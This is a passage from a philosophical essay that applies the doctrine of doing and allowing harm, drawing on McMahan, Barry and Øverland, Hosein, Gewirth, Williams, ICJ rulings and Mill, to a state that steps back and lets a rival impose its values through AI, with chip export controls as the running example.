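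Chinese laboratories could also use American chips without importing them by renting time on machines in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This access seems to matter a good deal. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

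A laboratory can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of the same thing in February 2026. Openly released models, which anyone can download and modify, have helped both American and Chinese companies. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, that it had retrained on its own system's output. That October the chief executive of Airbnb said his company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba.

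A government is easier to blame for some of this help than for the rest. A government that licenses a chip sale to a rival has decided to supply that rival. If a rival copies a company's model in breach of the company's terms, the rival still benefits, but neither the company nor its government decided to help it.

### Whose net, and who moved it

Chip controls are a barrier, and philosophers have argued for decades about people who remove barriers. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan set out the cases that most of them still use. A man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a self-standing net where he will land. The man's enemy pulls the net away, and the man dies. In another version, the firefighter moves the net himself to catch people jumping from a second building. McMahan thinks that the enemy kills the man but the firefighter only lets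 him die, although both remove the net.

In a less dramatic example, a man has given his accountant full power of attorney. The man learns that, because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away a tenth of the man's income to save lives in a remote, impoverished village, and he phones to stop the payment. Villagers will die because he made the call, but it seems he merely let them die.

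These verdicts are a problem for any account that treats all such cases alike. Foot calls removing a barrier "enabling" and counts it as allowing, so the enemy would merely allow harm, which seems too lenient. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* points out that on Quinn's account the most direct contribution in every case is an action, so even the firefighter would do harm.

McMahan instead asks whether the person who removed the barrier also provided it, whether it needs anything more from him, and whether it is already working. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* states his rule: someone who removes a barrier merely allows the harm if he provided it and it either needs more from him or has not yet started to work. Otherwise he does harm. The thought is that a person who is still giving aid may stop, but once the aid is complete, the victim is safe and taking it away is an attack. The firefighter's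 net stands up without him, but nobody has landed in it yet, and the village's money has not left the bank, so neither barrier has started to work.

Suppose A has export controls that keep advanced chips from B, and it lifts them out of humility, because it no longer thinks it should decide which countries get to build powerful AI. A provided the controls, and they are already working, so the verdict under McMahan's rule depends on whether they sustain themselves. They don't, because A has to keep paying people to read licence applications, inspect cargo and trace smugglers through shell companies. On McMahan's rule, then, A only allows what follows. The verdict is the same whether the controls expire by themselves or continue until parliament repeals them, since they take work to enforce either way. That is an advantage over Donagan's test, which made a great deal depend on an expiry clause.

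It also doesn't matter if a new government lifts its predecessor's controls. McMahan accepts that one person can act on behalf of another, or as part of a team, so a second firefighter could have moved the net on the first one's behalf. But if the controls work only because an ally refuses to export the machines that make advanced chips, part of the barrier belongs to the ally. If A bullied the ally into selling, it would be removing somebody else's net.

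Under McMahan's rule, whether A does harm or merely allows it by withdrawing a safeguard it built depends on whether the safeguard still needs A's support. Suppose A funds a free service that checks AI tutors for hidden political slant and warns schools when it finds any. The service needs staff and computers, so if A stops funding it, A merely allows schools to go unwarned. Now suppose A published the checking software years ago, and schools in forty countries run it on their own machines at no expense to A. If A uses its copyright to make them delete it, A takes away something that was already working and needed nothing more from A. McMahan's rule would count this as doing harm, even though A wrote the software.

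The rule has at least one implausible result. If somebody opens the trap door under an innocent man standing on a gallows with a noose round his neck, anyone would call it killing. But if that person owns the trap door, it holds the man up only as long as the owner keeps lending it, so it may not count as self-sustaining. In that case, the rule implies that the owner only lets the man die.

Critics have complained that the enemy is malicious and the firefighter admirable, and that this difference could explain our reactions whatever we think about the net. Woollard answers with a pair of cases in which the motive stays the same. A private citizen takes a net from under a falling man to catch his own wife, who is trapped in a burning building nearby. If the net is his own, Woollard thinks he merely allows the man's death and may take it. If the net belongs to the falling man, he does harm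 and may not. She adds a less comfortable case, in which he removes his own net only because the heat might damage its expensive frame. Many people would call this murder, though few would say the same if he had never put the net there.

This variation ought to worry governments more than the original cases. A state that lifts chip controls so that its chipmakers can earn more is rather like the man protecting his frame. A humble state has a better motive, but it too is removing a protection that it could leave in place and doesn't need for saving anyone else. McMahan was not sure how much our reactions prove. He wrote that the intuitions behind the distinction may seem "not so well grounded as one could wish" once we understand it better.

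### One kind of case or three

Samuel Rickless thinks all of this is needlessly complicated. He counts every removal of a barrier as allowing, and holds that it is morally equivalent to other kinds of allowing. He thinks we react to the enemy as we do because of the enemy's malice. He argues that even a passer-by could move the net to save five people and would only be allowing the first man to die. The gallows is different because nothing threatened the man until somebody pulled the lever, so pulling it starts the harmful sequence instead of removing a barrier to it.

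If Rickless is right, A merely allows B's victory whether it lifts its own controls or bullies an ally into dropping theirs. That seems too generous to A. Suppose a small country has paid for its own filter against manipulative models, and A's diplomats get it switched off to improve relations with B. Even if nobody in A is malicious and B's models were already a threat, the small country's citizens could reasonably say that A did something to them.

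Other philosophers treat these cases as a separate category, which Matthew Hanser calls preventing people from being saved. If a gunman shoots at you in a crowd, it seems you may duck, although the bullet will then hit the person behind you. But you may not grab that person and use him as a shield. Hanser suggests that ducking only prevents the person from being saved, since your body would have stopped the bullet, whereas using him as a shield kills him.

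Hanser thinks preventing someone from being saved is a way of doing harm, and that it infringes a negative right, as killing does. Yet he considers it no worse in itself than letting somebody die. This counts against Foot and Quinn, who explain why killing is worse by saying that negative rights are stronger. For A the practical result is much like McMahan's, because Hanser also thinks that preventing a rescue is worse when the resources the victim needs don't belong to the person who takes them away. A may avoid a harm even if it then falls on somebody else, but A may not take away protection that belongs to somebody else.

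Timothy Hall calls such cases denials of resources. He argues that their moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource, whereas killing somebody with a rock is wrong whoever owns the rock. He also thinks that the rule against killing comes from rights people have before any political order exists, and that rules about denying resources do not. This makes his view harder to apply to states than to firefighters, because states write many of the laws and treaties that settle who has a right to what. If A drafts an agreement that gives its allies no claim on its chip controls, it has partly created its own excuse. Hall's view is more useful when those rights don't depend on A alone, as when a treaty promises A's protection in return for military bases.

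Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland developed their version in a 2016 book about what rich countries owe the global poor. They ask whether an agent is relevant to a harm because of something she did, and whether a complete causal process runs from that action to the victim. If Sue pushes a cart down a hill and it injures Bill, both conditions hold, so she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she fails to put a rock in its way, neither holds, so she allows harm. If she takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart, she has acted, but no process runs from her through the cart to Bill, so Barry and Øverland say she enables the harm.

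They support this with surveys. Nearly everyone agrees about the first two cases, but people disagree about the third. People are much more likely to say that Sue does harm if she knows Bill will be badly injured and could easily leave the rock alone. A government that lifts its controls knowing that B will win should expect a similar reaction.

Barry and Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it, because those who do or enable harm normally "give rise to cost", meaning that where they are or what they do makes somebody else suffer. Barry explains in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (2019) that the victim can tell such a person, "I would be doing just fine if you were not around."

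This complaint fits some kinds of stepping back better than others. Schools that lose A's checking service can't say they would have been fine without A, because without A there would have been no service. But if A sells B the chips on which it trains its models, people who live under B's values may well be able to say so. Barry's example of enabling is a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its population. He considers knowingly giving others the means to do harm an especially bad way of contributing to it.

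A government that lifts its export controls should therefore consider the rule change separately from any chip sales that follow. If A drops the rule and nobody sells chips to B, very little has changed. Once the chips arrive, A's economy is supplying B's programme. A could reply that a private company made the sale, but A decided whether that sale was legal, and its claim to be a bystander is even weaker if it takes a share of the proceeds.

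Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, raises a difficulty that matters more for states than for cases involving carts. Barry and Øverland explain a complete causal process mainly in physical terms, as a transfer or release of energy. But an online donation or a new law can also be part of an unbroken sequence. They say they are not trying to cover such cases, yet these include almost everything a government does. No energy travels from a vote in A's parliament to a classroom where a child is using B's tutor, but it would be absurd to conclude that parliaments can never do harm.

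Woollard would look at who has a claim to the barrier. She suggests that when rich countries negotiate unfair trade agreements, their conduct is closer to doing harm if the poor have a claim to the missing protection based on more than need, and closer to allowing harm if the rich countries have such a claim. Barry replies that ownership can make one case of enabling harm much worse than another without turning it into doing harm. Much of this dispute is about labels, since Woollard agrees that allowing harm by acting is harder to justify than allowing it by not acting.

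Barry and Øverland disagree more seriously with Woollard about how much a person must sacrifice. Suppose a runaway cart is about to crush your arm or leg, and you can save it only by moving a rock that is shielding a stranger from another cart. Barry and Øverland think you plainly may not move the rock, and Woollard is not convinced. If Barry and Øverland are right, a government can hardly lift its chip controls to spare its manufacturers lost sales.

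Removing a barrier can be worse when others have relied on it. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly because of cases in which people act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place. An ally may have closed its own AI programme because it trusted A's controls to hold B back. If A then lifts them, the ally is worse protected than if A had never had any controls, because it has lost years in which it could have built something itself. A critic of A might say that this seems the clearest case in which withdrawing is worse than never having intervened, and that it doesn't depend on who owned the barrier.

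### Tying other people's hands

A state can also abstain by making others abstain with it. A government that doubts anyone's right to choose values for the world may forbid its own companies to build transformative AI, or press its allies not to build it. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced would impose such a ban on domestic companies and aim for international agreements.

In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Hosein considers an argument that would make such a state more than a bystander. Suppose someone attacks me with a baseball bat, trying to break my legs. I could parry the blows with my cricket bat, but you tie my hands, and the attacker succeeds. You didn't break my legs, but you seem to be complicit. States do much the same when they limit how we may defend ourselves. Suppose a mother who has lost custody of her son has good reason to think that his father is abusing him. The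 law forbids her to take him away herself, so she reports the abuse, and the authorities come too late to save him from brain damage. If she could have rescued him, perhaps the state is as responsible for the injury as if one of its own officials had caused it.

Hosein first notes that this argument covers few cases. Many victims could never have defended themselves, because they were too weak or were attacked by surprise, so the state's restrictions did not harm them. Similarly, if A forbids a small ally to build a rival to B's AI system, and the ally had no realistic chance of building one, A has not deprived anyone of an alternative. The argument is stronger if A shuts down a company that was a year from releasing a model that schools wanted to buy.

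Hosein then gives two replies. In the first, he returns to the driver who can save five drowning people only by running over somebody on the road. Now the five are drowning because the driver gave a villain the harpoon that punctured their raft. The driver is complicit, so his duty to rescue them is especially strong, but he still may not run the other person over. Complicity in a harm therefore doesn't make the duty to prevent it as weighty as the duty not to do harm. If A helped B to win by restricting its own companies, A owes the people under B's values more than an uninvolved state would, but it still isn't entitled to impose its own values on others to make up for what it did.

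The second reply is that a state, unlike a kidnapper, doesn't normally wrong us when it restricts what we may do. A single authority can enforce everyone's rights more consistently and impartially than we could each enforce our own, and this makes each of us safer. The restrictions expose us to some risk, but the state imposes that risk fairly in return for a benefit we all share. Hosein argues that if the state doesn't wrong us by exposing us to the risk, it doesn't wrong us when the harm happens, and so it isn't complicit.

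This argument is convincing for the police but much weaker for A. The law that stops me from carrying a weapon also forbids my attacker to carry one, which is a large part of why the bargain is fair. A's ban binds A's companies but leaves B free, so the people who would have used those companies' models give up a defence against B and get no protection from B in exchange. A might still argue that the ban has another shared benefit, because it could protect them from dangerous systems built at home. Whether that is enough depends on how dangerous those systems would have been, and a government that forbids them purely out of humility about values can't rely on that justification.

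Allies differ from companies because A has no authority over them. If A threatens an ally with tariffs until it abandons its AI programme, A is much closer to the person with the rope than to a legislature. An alliance in which every member has agreed to the same limits would be fairer, but members usually accept such limits in return for protection.

Hosein allows for a bargain of this kind. He notes that, on a view familiar from Hobbes, a state may restrict our freedom only if it accepts a responsibility to protect us, and that a state which jails somebody must feed him and keep him safe from other inmates. He doesn't think this makes failing to protect morally equivalent to harming. But it does mean a government that bans domestic alternatives to B's models can't then tell its citizens to look after themselves. It could at least make the sellers of B's models disclose whose values the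 models contain.

### The poisoned teapot

Suppose A has removed no barrier and kept nobody from acting, but B's engineers learned from A's published research and trained their first models on A's chips. A has then already contributed to B's AI. Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have both asked what the doctrine of doing and allowing implies when we could now prevent a harm that we set in motion.

*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Hanna's example of a woman who puts a lethal dose of poison in a teapot in the morning. A man drinks from the pot at the same time every afternoon, and he will die unless she warns him. If she keeps quiet, she allows what she did that morning to become a killing, but her silence isn't a second killing. In Hanna's terms, she lets herself have killed him.

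Hanna uses two cases to test how bad it is to let oneself have done harm. In the first, the woman who poisoned the pot can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. It seems that she has to warn the man, even though she should save the five if keeping quiet were merely allowing harm, since we should normally save the larger number. In the second, five people are about to drink from the pot, and she can reach them in time only by driving over an innocent person who lies unconscious on a narrow mountain path. It seems that she must not do this, even though she should if keeping quiet were the same as killing, since she would then be choosing between killing five and killing one. Letting oneself have done harm is therefore harder to justify than merely allowing harm, but easier to justify than doing it.

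The result is plausible but hard to explain. Persson describes two ideas that a defender of the distinction might use. The first gives special importance to what I do now, which explains why the woman may not run anybody over, but not why she must put her own victim before five strangers. The second gives my own agency, past and present, more importance than everybody else's, and it has the opposite problem. The defender seems to need both, but Persson calls the first mysterious, and he thinks that caring more about my own violations of people's rights than about anyone else's has an air of "repulsive moral self-indulgence."

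Persson's example involves a spasm. A woman feels her finger beginning to tighten on a trigger, and unless she suppresses the movement, the gun will kill somebody. He doubts that it can matter morally whether a twitch comes from inside her body or from somewhere else. A state can face a similar situation. An export office may be about to ship chips to B under an order that a previous government approved, and the shipment will go ahead unless a minister stops it. Persson's doubt is less convincing here, since the office works for the minister. A government that lets its own agencies proceed is usually in a worse position than one that lets somebody else's proceed.

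The philosopher Charlotte Franziska Unruh argues in *Letting Climate Change* (2021) that these examples have the same structure as real problems. A country that burned coal for a century has emissions in the atmosphere that will harm people unless it acts to limit the damage. If it does nothing now, it lets itself do harm. Unruh thinks such cases are best understood as unusual cases of allowing harm, and she argues separately for why our own agency matters morally. On her view, we allow the harm, but we have an additional reason to stop it because we started it.

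A leading AI power is more like the old industrial country than the poisoner. Its scientists published their work to advance the subject and its companies sold chips to make money, but few of them wanted anybody to live under B's values. Still, emissions warm the planet without anyone else's help, whereas a chip spreads B's values only if B decides to use it that way. How much B's decision reduces A's responsibility is a further question, and it matters even more for A's past contributions than for its present conduct.

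What A contributed also matters. If A's government approved a large chip sale after its advisers had warned what B would do, that was fairly close to putting poison in the pot. When A's companies publish a model worldwide, they are more like a chemist who publishes a formula with many good uses. If B's laboratories copied a model in breach of its terms, A is like a pharmacist whose stock was stolen. She didn't poison anyone, but she should certainly warn people if she knows where the poison went. Hanna also points out that we seem to have a stronger duty to stop a threat we created recently than one we created long ago, though defenders of the doctrine struggle to explain why. If that is right, A has a stronger duty to stop a threat created by last year's chip licences than one created by research its universities published twenty years ago.

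Hanna's tests limit how A may respond. The woman must warn her victim, but she may not run over a bystander to reach him. Similarly, A's past help for B gives it a stronger duty to protect people from B's values, which perhaps takes priority even over funding a more effective aid programme elsewhere. A could stop supplying B, pay for independent checks on B's models or help schools abroad to buy alternatives. But it may not impose its own values on people who never accepted them, because that would be a new harm, which its past help for B doesn't permit.

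The accounts disagree most about barriers that A didn't provide or no longer has to maintain.

| How A steps back | How the accounts classify it | How hard it is to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts its own chip controls, leaving actual sales aside | Allowing for McMahan and Rickless; a third category for Hanser, Hall, and Barry and Øverland | No harder than other allowing for McMahan, Rickless and Hanser; harder for Barry and Øverland; for Hall, it depends who has a right to the protection |
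| Licenses chip sales to B | Enabling for Barry and Øverland, by supplying the means | Considerably harder than allowing |
| Stops paying for a safeguard it built and still runs | Allowing for McMahan and Rickless, and apparently for the others if A only stops paying | Easier, unless others reasonably relied on it |
| Withdraws a safeguard that already works without its help, or removes an ally's | Doing for McMahan; allowing for Rickless; a third category for the others | Nearly as hard as other doing for McMahan; much easier for Rickless |
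| Forbids companies or allies to compete with B | Complicity on the tied-hands argument, unless the restriction is fair | Harder than allowing; A owes extra protection to those it restricted |
| Leaves its past contributions to take effect | Between doing and allowing for Hanna; an unusual kind of allowing for Unruh | Harder than allowing, easier than doing |

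## Whether the rival's own choice relieves the abstaining state, and when a state must prevent

Even if A sold B its chips and published the research B learned from, B freely chose to impose its values. Many people think such a choice shifts responsibility for the harm onto whoever makes it. A could then admit that its abstention opened the way for B but deny responsibility for what B did. People who think A merely allowed B's victory tend to find this argument persuasive. Bennett, who denied that doing and allowing differ in themselves, was inclined to reject it, and anyone who thinks governments answer for whatever they could have regulated will want to limit it.

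### When somebody else acts in between

Alan Gewirth gave the idea its best-known statement in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981). In his example, terrorists threaten to destroy a distant city with nuclear weapons unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse and would not be responsible for the deaths in the city. He relies on what he calls the principle of the intervening action. Under this principle, a person whose act or omission is causally connected to a harm is not morally responsible for it if somebody else acts in between, knows the relevant circumstances, and either intends the harm or produces it recklessly. Gewirth also gives a real case, that of Martin Luther King Jr., whose critics blamed him for the riots and deaths that followed his civil rights demonstrations. On this principle, King's violent opponents were responsible for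 them.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found a similar idea in the way courts and ordinary people talk about causes. In an example from *Causation in the Law* (1959), a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken. As the flames are dying, a second man, acting independently, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. We say that the second man caused the forest fire. If an ordinary breeze had fanned the flames instead, we would blame the first man, although his own conduct would have been the same. Hart and Honoré think we normally stop looking for a cause when we reach a voluntary act intended to produce the result. An act is not fully voluntary if the agent was under threat or badly mistaken about the facts.

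In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Hosein uses this idea against the claim that a state is responsible for every killing its policies influence. A higher cigarette tax leads some people to move house or change jobs, and so affects who is nearby when a murderer is looking for a victim. Hosein compares this to accidentally tripping a stranger at an airport. She misses her flight, and somebody murders her while she waits for the next one. She would be alive if you hadn't tripped her, but you plainly didn't kill her. Hosein gives two explanations that he thinks are complementary: several events separate the trip from the death, and one of them is another agent's intentional act.

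He adds that merely having some effect on a wrongdoer doesn't make someone an accomplice. If a murderer was in a rage because his favourite sports star had fumbled, the star is not complicit. Accomplices contribute in particular ways, such as encouraging the crime or deliberately supplying the means. Sudan's government became complicit when it armed the Janjaweed militia for raids in Darfur. In the basic version of the two-state case, A does nothing of this kind.

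B knows what it is doing and intends people to live under its values, as Gewirth's principle requires. But the principle also requires B to act between A's conduct and the harm. B's choice does come in between if A abstains before B trains its models, but not if B has already trained them when A decides not to keep them out. It would be odd if A's responsibility depended on this order, so a defender of the principle should probably say that B is the author of the harm regardless of when it made its choice.

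Another difficulty is that other people choose after B does. Head teachers decide whether to buy B's tutors, and hospital managers decide whether to install its medical systems. If responsibility always passed to the last person who chose freely, B could pass it on to them. Hart and Honoré's conditions suggest that B can't do this when a school has no real alternative or doesn't know whose values it is buying, because the school's choice is then not free and informed. But the more alternatives the school has, and the more it knows about them, the less B is imposing its values.

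### Jim and the captain

Bernard Williams gives a different reason for caring whose decision brings about a harm. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he attacks negative responsibility, the idea that we are as responsible for what we allow or fail to prevent as for what we bring about ourselves. His example is Jim, a botanist who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to kill twenty captives to discourage protests. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim kills one himself. If Jim refuses, Pedro, one of the captain's men, will kill all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the captives and villagers are begging him to accept.

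A utilitarian, who thinks we should always bring about the greatest total welfare, will say that Jim should obviously shoot. Williams suspects that this is the right answer but denies that it is obvious. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do. If Jim refuses, he might have some responsibility for the twenty deaths, but Williams denies that he makes them happen. Describing the deaths as an effect Jim has on the world through Pedro ignores the fact that Pedro has his own intentions and does the killing. And if Jim had to adjust his conduct whenever somebody like the captain changed the options, other people's projects would determine how he lived. Williams thinks this attacks a person's integrity, because it separates his actions from his deepest convictions.

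The point about Pedro helps A. B has its own aims, so it is misleading to describe B's victory as something A does through B. The point about integrity helps less, because A's ministers, like trustees, can't put their own scruples first.

The example also gives A less support than Williams's attack on negative responsibility suggests. He thinks Jim probably should shoot, surely in large part because the captives want him to. Nobody has begged A to impose its values. But suppose parents in a third country asked A for an AI tutor because B's was the only one they could get. If A refused because it doubted its right to influence anybody's children, it would seem a little too scrupulous. A would probably not be imposing anything by agreeing, since the parents asked for the tutor and could still refuse it.

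### The uncle at the pond

Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, will say that B's choice is one of the facts A has to take into account. Suppose a passer-by could easily save a child from drowning in a pond. In one version, the child slipped. In another, her uncle is holding her head under the water and will run away if anybody shouts. The uncle's free choice makes him a murderer, but it gives the passer-by no reason to keep walking. If anything, we might be more shocked by a passer-by who failed to shout than by one who ignored the child who slipped.

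Gewirth could accept that the passer-by has to shout. His principle concerns who is responsible for the child's death, and somebody can fail in a duty to help without being responsible for the death. But the difference is slight when the passer-by could have saved the child with one word. The principle is more plausible for Abrams, who could save the city only by doing something terrible. That suggests he is excused partly because he had no decent way to stop the terrorists, and not only because the choice was theirs. A's excuse may likewise depend on whether it could have stopped B without wronging anybody.

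Courts don't always accept another person's free choice as an excuse. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely and knew what he was doing, but the Court of Appeal still held the decorator liable, because he had a duty to take care of the house and theft was the very risk that locking the door would have guarded against. Hart and Honoré recognise cases like this, in which somebody wrongly gives others an opportunity to do harm.

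We can change Hosein's airport example in the same way. Suppose you know that a murderer is waiting in the departure lounge for a particular passenger. She is running for her plane, and you only need to hold the door for a moment so that she can board, but you let it close. The murderer is still the one who kills her, but you foresaw the killing and could easily have prevented it, so you can't plead distance or surprise. A is in a similar position because, by stipulation, it knows what B will do and can stop B. B imposes the values by its own free choice, but that doesn't show that A was entitled to let B do so.

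### What international law requires

Philosophers' examples are mostly about passers-by, but international lawyers have had to decide when a state is responsible for failing to stop someone else's wrong. The International Law Commission is the UN's expert body for codifying international law. Its *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) defines such an act as "an action or omission" that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its international obligations. According to the commentary, the French text uses *fait* for "act" because *acte* would hardly suggest an omission.

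A therefore couldn't defend itself in law merely by saying it did nothing. But an omission is wrongful only if the state had an obligation to act, and the articles leave the content of those obligations to treaties and customary law. A government that declines to lend its neighbour money breaches no obligation unless it had agreed to make the loan. The commentary also states the basic principle that each state is responsible for its own conduct in respect of its own obligations, so if A had a duty to stop B, A's wrong would be its own failure to try.

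The most important case concerns genocide, which states that join the Genocide Convention of 1948 agree to prevent as well as punish. Opinio Juris' *The “Capacity to Influence”, State Responsibility, and the Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (2024) quotes the legal scholar William Schabas, who says the Convention's drafters left almost no indication of how much prevention they had in mind. The International Court of Justice (2007) had to decide how much the Convention required when Bosnia sued Serbia over the war of the 1990s. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces took the town of Srebrenica and killed most of its Muslim men within a few days. The government in Belgrade had given these forces political, military and financial support for years.

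The Court held that Serbia had not committed the genocide. The killers were neither organs of the Serbian state nor completely dependent on it, and nobody had proved that they were following its instructions or were under its effective control during the massacre. The Court also held that Serbia was not complicit. Its aid had helped equip the killers, but Serbia would have been complicit only if it had supplied the aid while fully aware that genocide was under way or about to begin. The killers had decided on genocide only shortly before they acted, and the evidence did not show conclusively that anyone had told the government in Belgrade.

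But the Court did hold that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. It tied this duty to a state's capacity to influence the likely perpetrators, which depends partly on its distance from the events and the strength of its political links with them. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the Convention, and the Court found that its claim to have been powerless "hardly tallies with their known influence". The duty arises as soon as a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, so Serbia did not need to be certain about what would happen.

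The judgment mentions a conversation relevant to A's excuse. The American general Wesley Clark testified that he had asked Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's president at the time of the massacre, how he could have let the Bosnian Serb commander kill all those people. Clark said Milošević answered that he had warned the commander, "but he didn't listen to me." Milošević denied saying this. Either way, the Court did not think that the commander's free choice to kill relieved Serbia of its own duty, and it concluded that Serbia had taken no initiative to prevent the massacre.

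Serbia also could not have escaped responsibility by proving that its efforts would have failed. The Court described the duty as one of conduct rather than result. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, partly because several states might together achieve what one could not. The stipulation in the two-state case therefore matters less than it seems to, since under such a duty A would have to try to stop B even if nobody knew whether it could succeed. However, a state breaches the duty only if the genocide takes place, so luck still affects whether it has done wrong.

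The Court said that complicity results from commission and failure to prevent from omission, and that the differences between them are too significant for the law to treat them alike. This gives some support to the view that A has done something less serious than B. But Serbia's omission was still a breach in its own right, and someone who merely calls A's conduct "allowing" may not want to admit as much about A.

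### From the climate to AI values

The International Court of Justice returned to omissions in July 2025, in its advisory opinion on climate change for the UN General Assembly. Such opinions are not legally binding, but national and international courts are expected to refer to this one, according to *Climate*, an article from the UN information office UNRIC. The Court found that customary law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the climate system, even if it has joined none of the climate treaties. A state may commit a wrongful act by failing to take appropriate action, including by licensing exploration for fossil fuels or subsidising them. The wrongful act is the breach of the obligation rather than the emissions themselves.

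The Court said that states have a duty to regulate private companies' emissions, in answer to some states' argument that they could not be responsible for them. A state that neglects this duty is responsible for its own neglect, so nobody has to show that the companies' conduct is attributable to the state. The Court also said that a state can be held responsible without proof that its breach caused particular damage, but that a state seeking compensation must prove a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage.

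No treaty or rule of customary law obliges a state to stop another state from building its values into AI systems, and states have not agreed that doing so is a wrong. In the Bosnian case, the Court refused to decide whether states have any general duty to prevent others from violating basic rules of international law, and limited its reasoning to the Genocide Convention. So A does not break international law by abstaining. At most, the law offers a way of thinking about what A morally ought to do.

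The analogy with genocide is closest in that the duty to prevent it covers crimes that other people commit outside a state's territory. But every state that signed the Convention had agreed that genocide is a crime and promised to help prevent it. The Court had also given Serbia specific orders two years before Srebrenica. A has made no such promise, and the wrong it would be preventing is much harder to define. The comparison would be quite strong if B's tutors taught children that a minority among them was vermin, but weak if they taught children to defer to their elders, which many parents might welcome.

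A's influence also differs in kind from Serbia's. Serbia was the killers' patron and could have threatened to withdraw its support. A is B's rival, so B has little reason to take its advice. A's influence comes from its market, its technical expertise and the standards that other countries copy. Under the Court's test, a country with a large market and several leading laboratories owes much more than a small country that buys all its AI from abroad. The test might also require more of B's close allies than of A, although in the two-state case we stipulate that A is the one able to stop B.

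The climate opinion is a better guide to A's responsibility for its own companies. If A's companies export tutors that manipulate children, A can't excuse itself by saying it didn't write the software, because it could have regulated the people who did. Neither this reasoning nor Sunstein and Vermeule's argument about regulation extends to B's companies. The harms also differ, because scientists can measure a country's carbon dioxide emissions and link them to heatwaves, but there is no comparable way to establish that a change in people's values has harmed them.

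The two legal decisions seem to support a fairly modest moral principle. If a state knows of a serious wrong and has effective and legitimate means of preventing it, it needs a better defence for not doing so than the fact that somebody else is committing the wrong. Whether B's imposition is serious enough depends on why imposing values is wrong.

### Mill and the despots

State A might say it has such a defence because states ought to stay out of one another's affairs. John Stuart Mill considered this argument in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859). He generally opposed sending armies to free people from their own rulers, because he thought people who had not won their own freedom would be unlikely to keep it. But he thought non-intervention could be a legitimate moral principle only if every government accepted it, including despots. Otherwise despots would help one another while free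 states stood by.

Mill took a recent example from 1849, when the Hungarians seemed likely to win their revolt against Austria until Russia sent an army and crushed it. He was not sure that England should have joined the Hungarians while they were fighting only Austria. But he held that "intervention to enforce non-intervention is always rightful, always moral, if not always prudent," and he thought that once Russia came in, England would have acted honourably by declaring that it would help the Hungarians.

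This is a serious challenge to A. If B is imposing its values on people in other countries, A can't describe its own restraint as respect for a rule against interference, because the rule has already broken down. But in Mill's example, England would have kept Russia out so that the Hungarians could settle their own future, and would not have acquired a right to govern Hungary. Similarly, B's conduct might entitle A to protect people from B, but not to choose their values.

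Mill was much less scrupulous about people he considered uncivilised. He had worked for the East India Company for most of his life, and in the same essay he denied that "barbarians" had the rights of a nation and defended British conquests in India. Beate Jahn, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Barbarian Thoughts* (2005) that readers can't simply set these passages aside, because Mill's account of intervention depends on a theory of history that ranks peoples by how civilised they are, and that theory justified imperialism. Her criticism matters for A even if nobody in its government would use Mill's vocabulary. A state that decides for itself who is a despot, and which foreigners are unable to choose for themselves, can easily mistake its own values for freedom, and B's leaders could reason in much the same way about A.

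I don't think this refutes the point about Hungary, a defender of Mill might say, because the Hungarians had made their wishes quite clear.

That reply does suggest that A has a stronger case for stopping B if the people A wants to protect have asked for help, and that A should help them in a way that leaves them free to disagree with A as well as with B.

### Preventing without imposing

Even if A has a duty to stop B from imposing its values, it doesn't follow that A may impose its own. A police officer with a duty to prevent a burglary can't fulfil it by burgling the house first, even though this would leave the burglar nothing to take. The officer has that duty because the contents belong to the householder, which is equally a reason for the officer not to take them. If A ought to stop B because people shouldn't have to live under values they never accepted and can't readily refuse, the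 same objection applies to A imposing its own values.

The Court built a similar limit into the duty to prevent genocide when it said that a state may act only within international law. A state's capacity to influence events therefore depends partly on what it can lawfully do. We can say the same about morality: A's capacity to prevent B's wrong includes only what A can do without committing a comparable wrong, and A's duty extends no further unless something else justifies that wrong.

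This point also weakens A's appeal to humility. A's doubt that it should choose values for other people is a reason not to impose its own, but hardly a reason to leave people unable to refuse B's. A could act on its duty in at least three other ways: by blocking B, bargaining with B for a halt on both sides, or protecting people's freedom to choose between systems.

Blocking B could mean keeping its models out of public schools, refusing to sell it chips, or helping other countries to inspect what they buy. These measures need inspectors and money, and some need allies who will not supply what A withholds. A could in theory go further and attack B's data centres. Rendall and colleagues point out that the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and they doubt that cyberattacks would reliably work. They also warn that states have gone to war because they feared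 a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. An attack would be reckless and well outside the lawful means that the Court had in mind.

Even peaceful blocking can be a kind of imposition. If A kept B's models away from everybody, people who would have chosen them would lose that choice. Requiring sellers to disclose whose values a model contains would leave these people free to choose. A ban is easier to defend where people can't choose for themselves, such as in a classroom of seven-year-olds, but even there parents may reasonably want a say.

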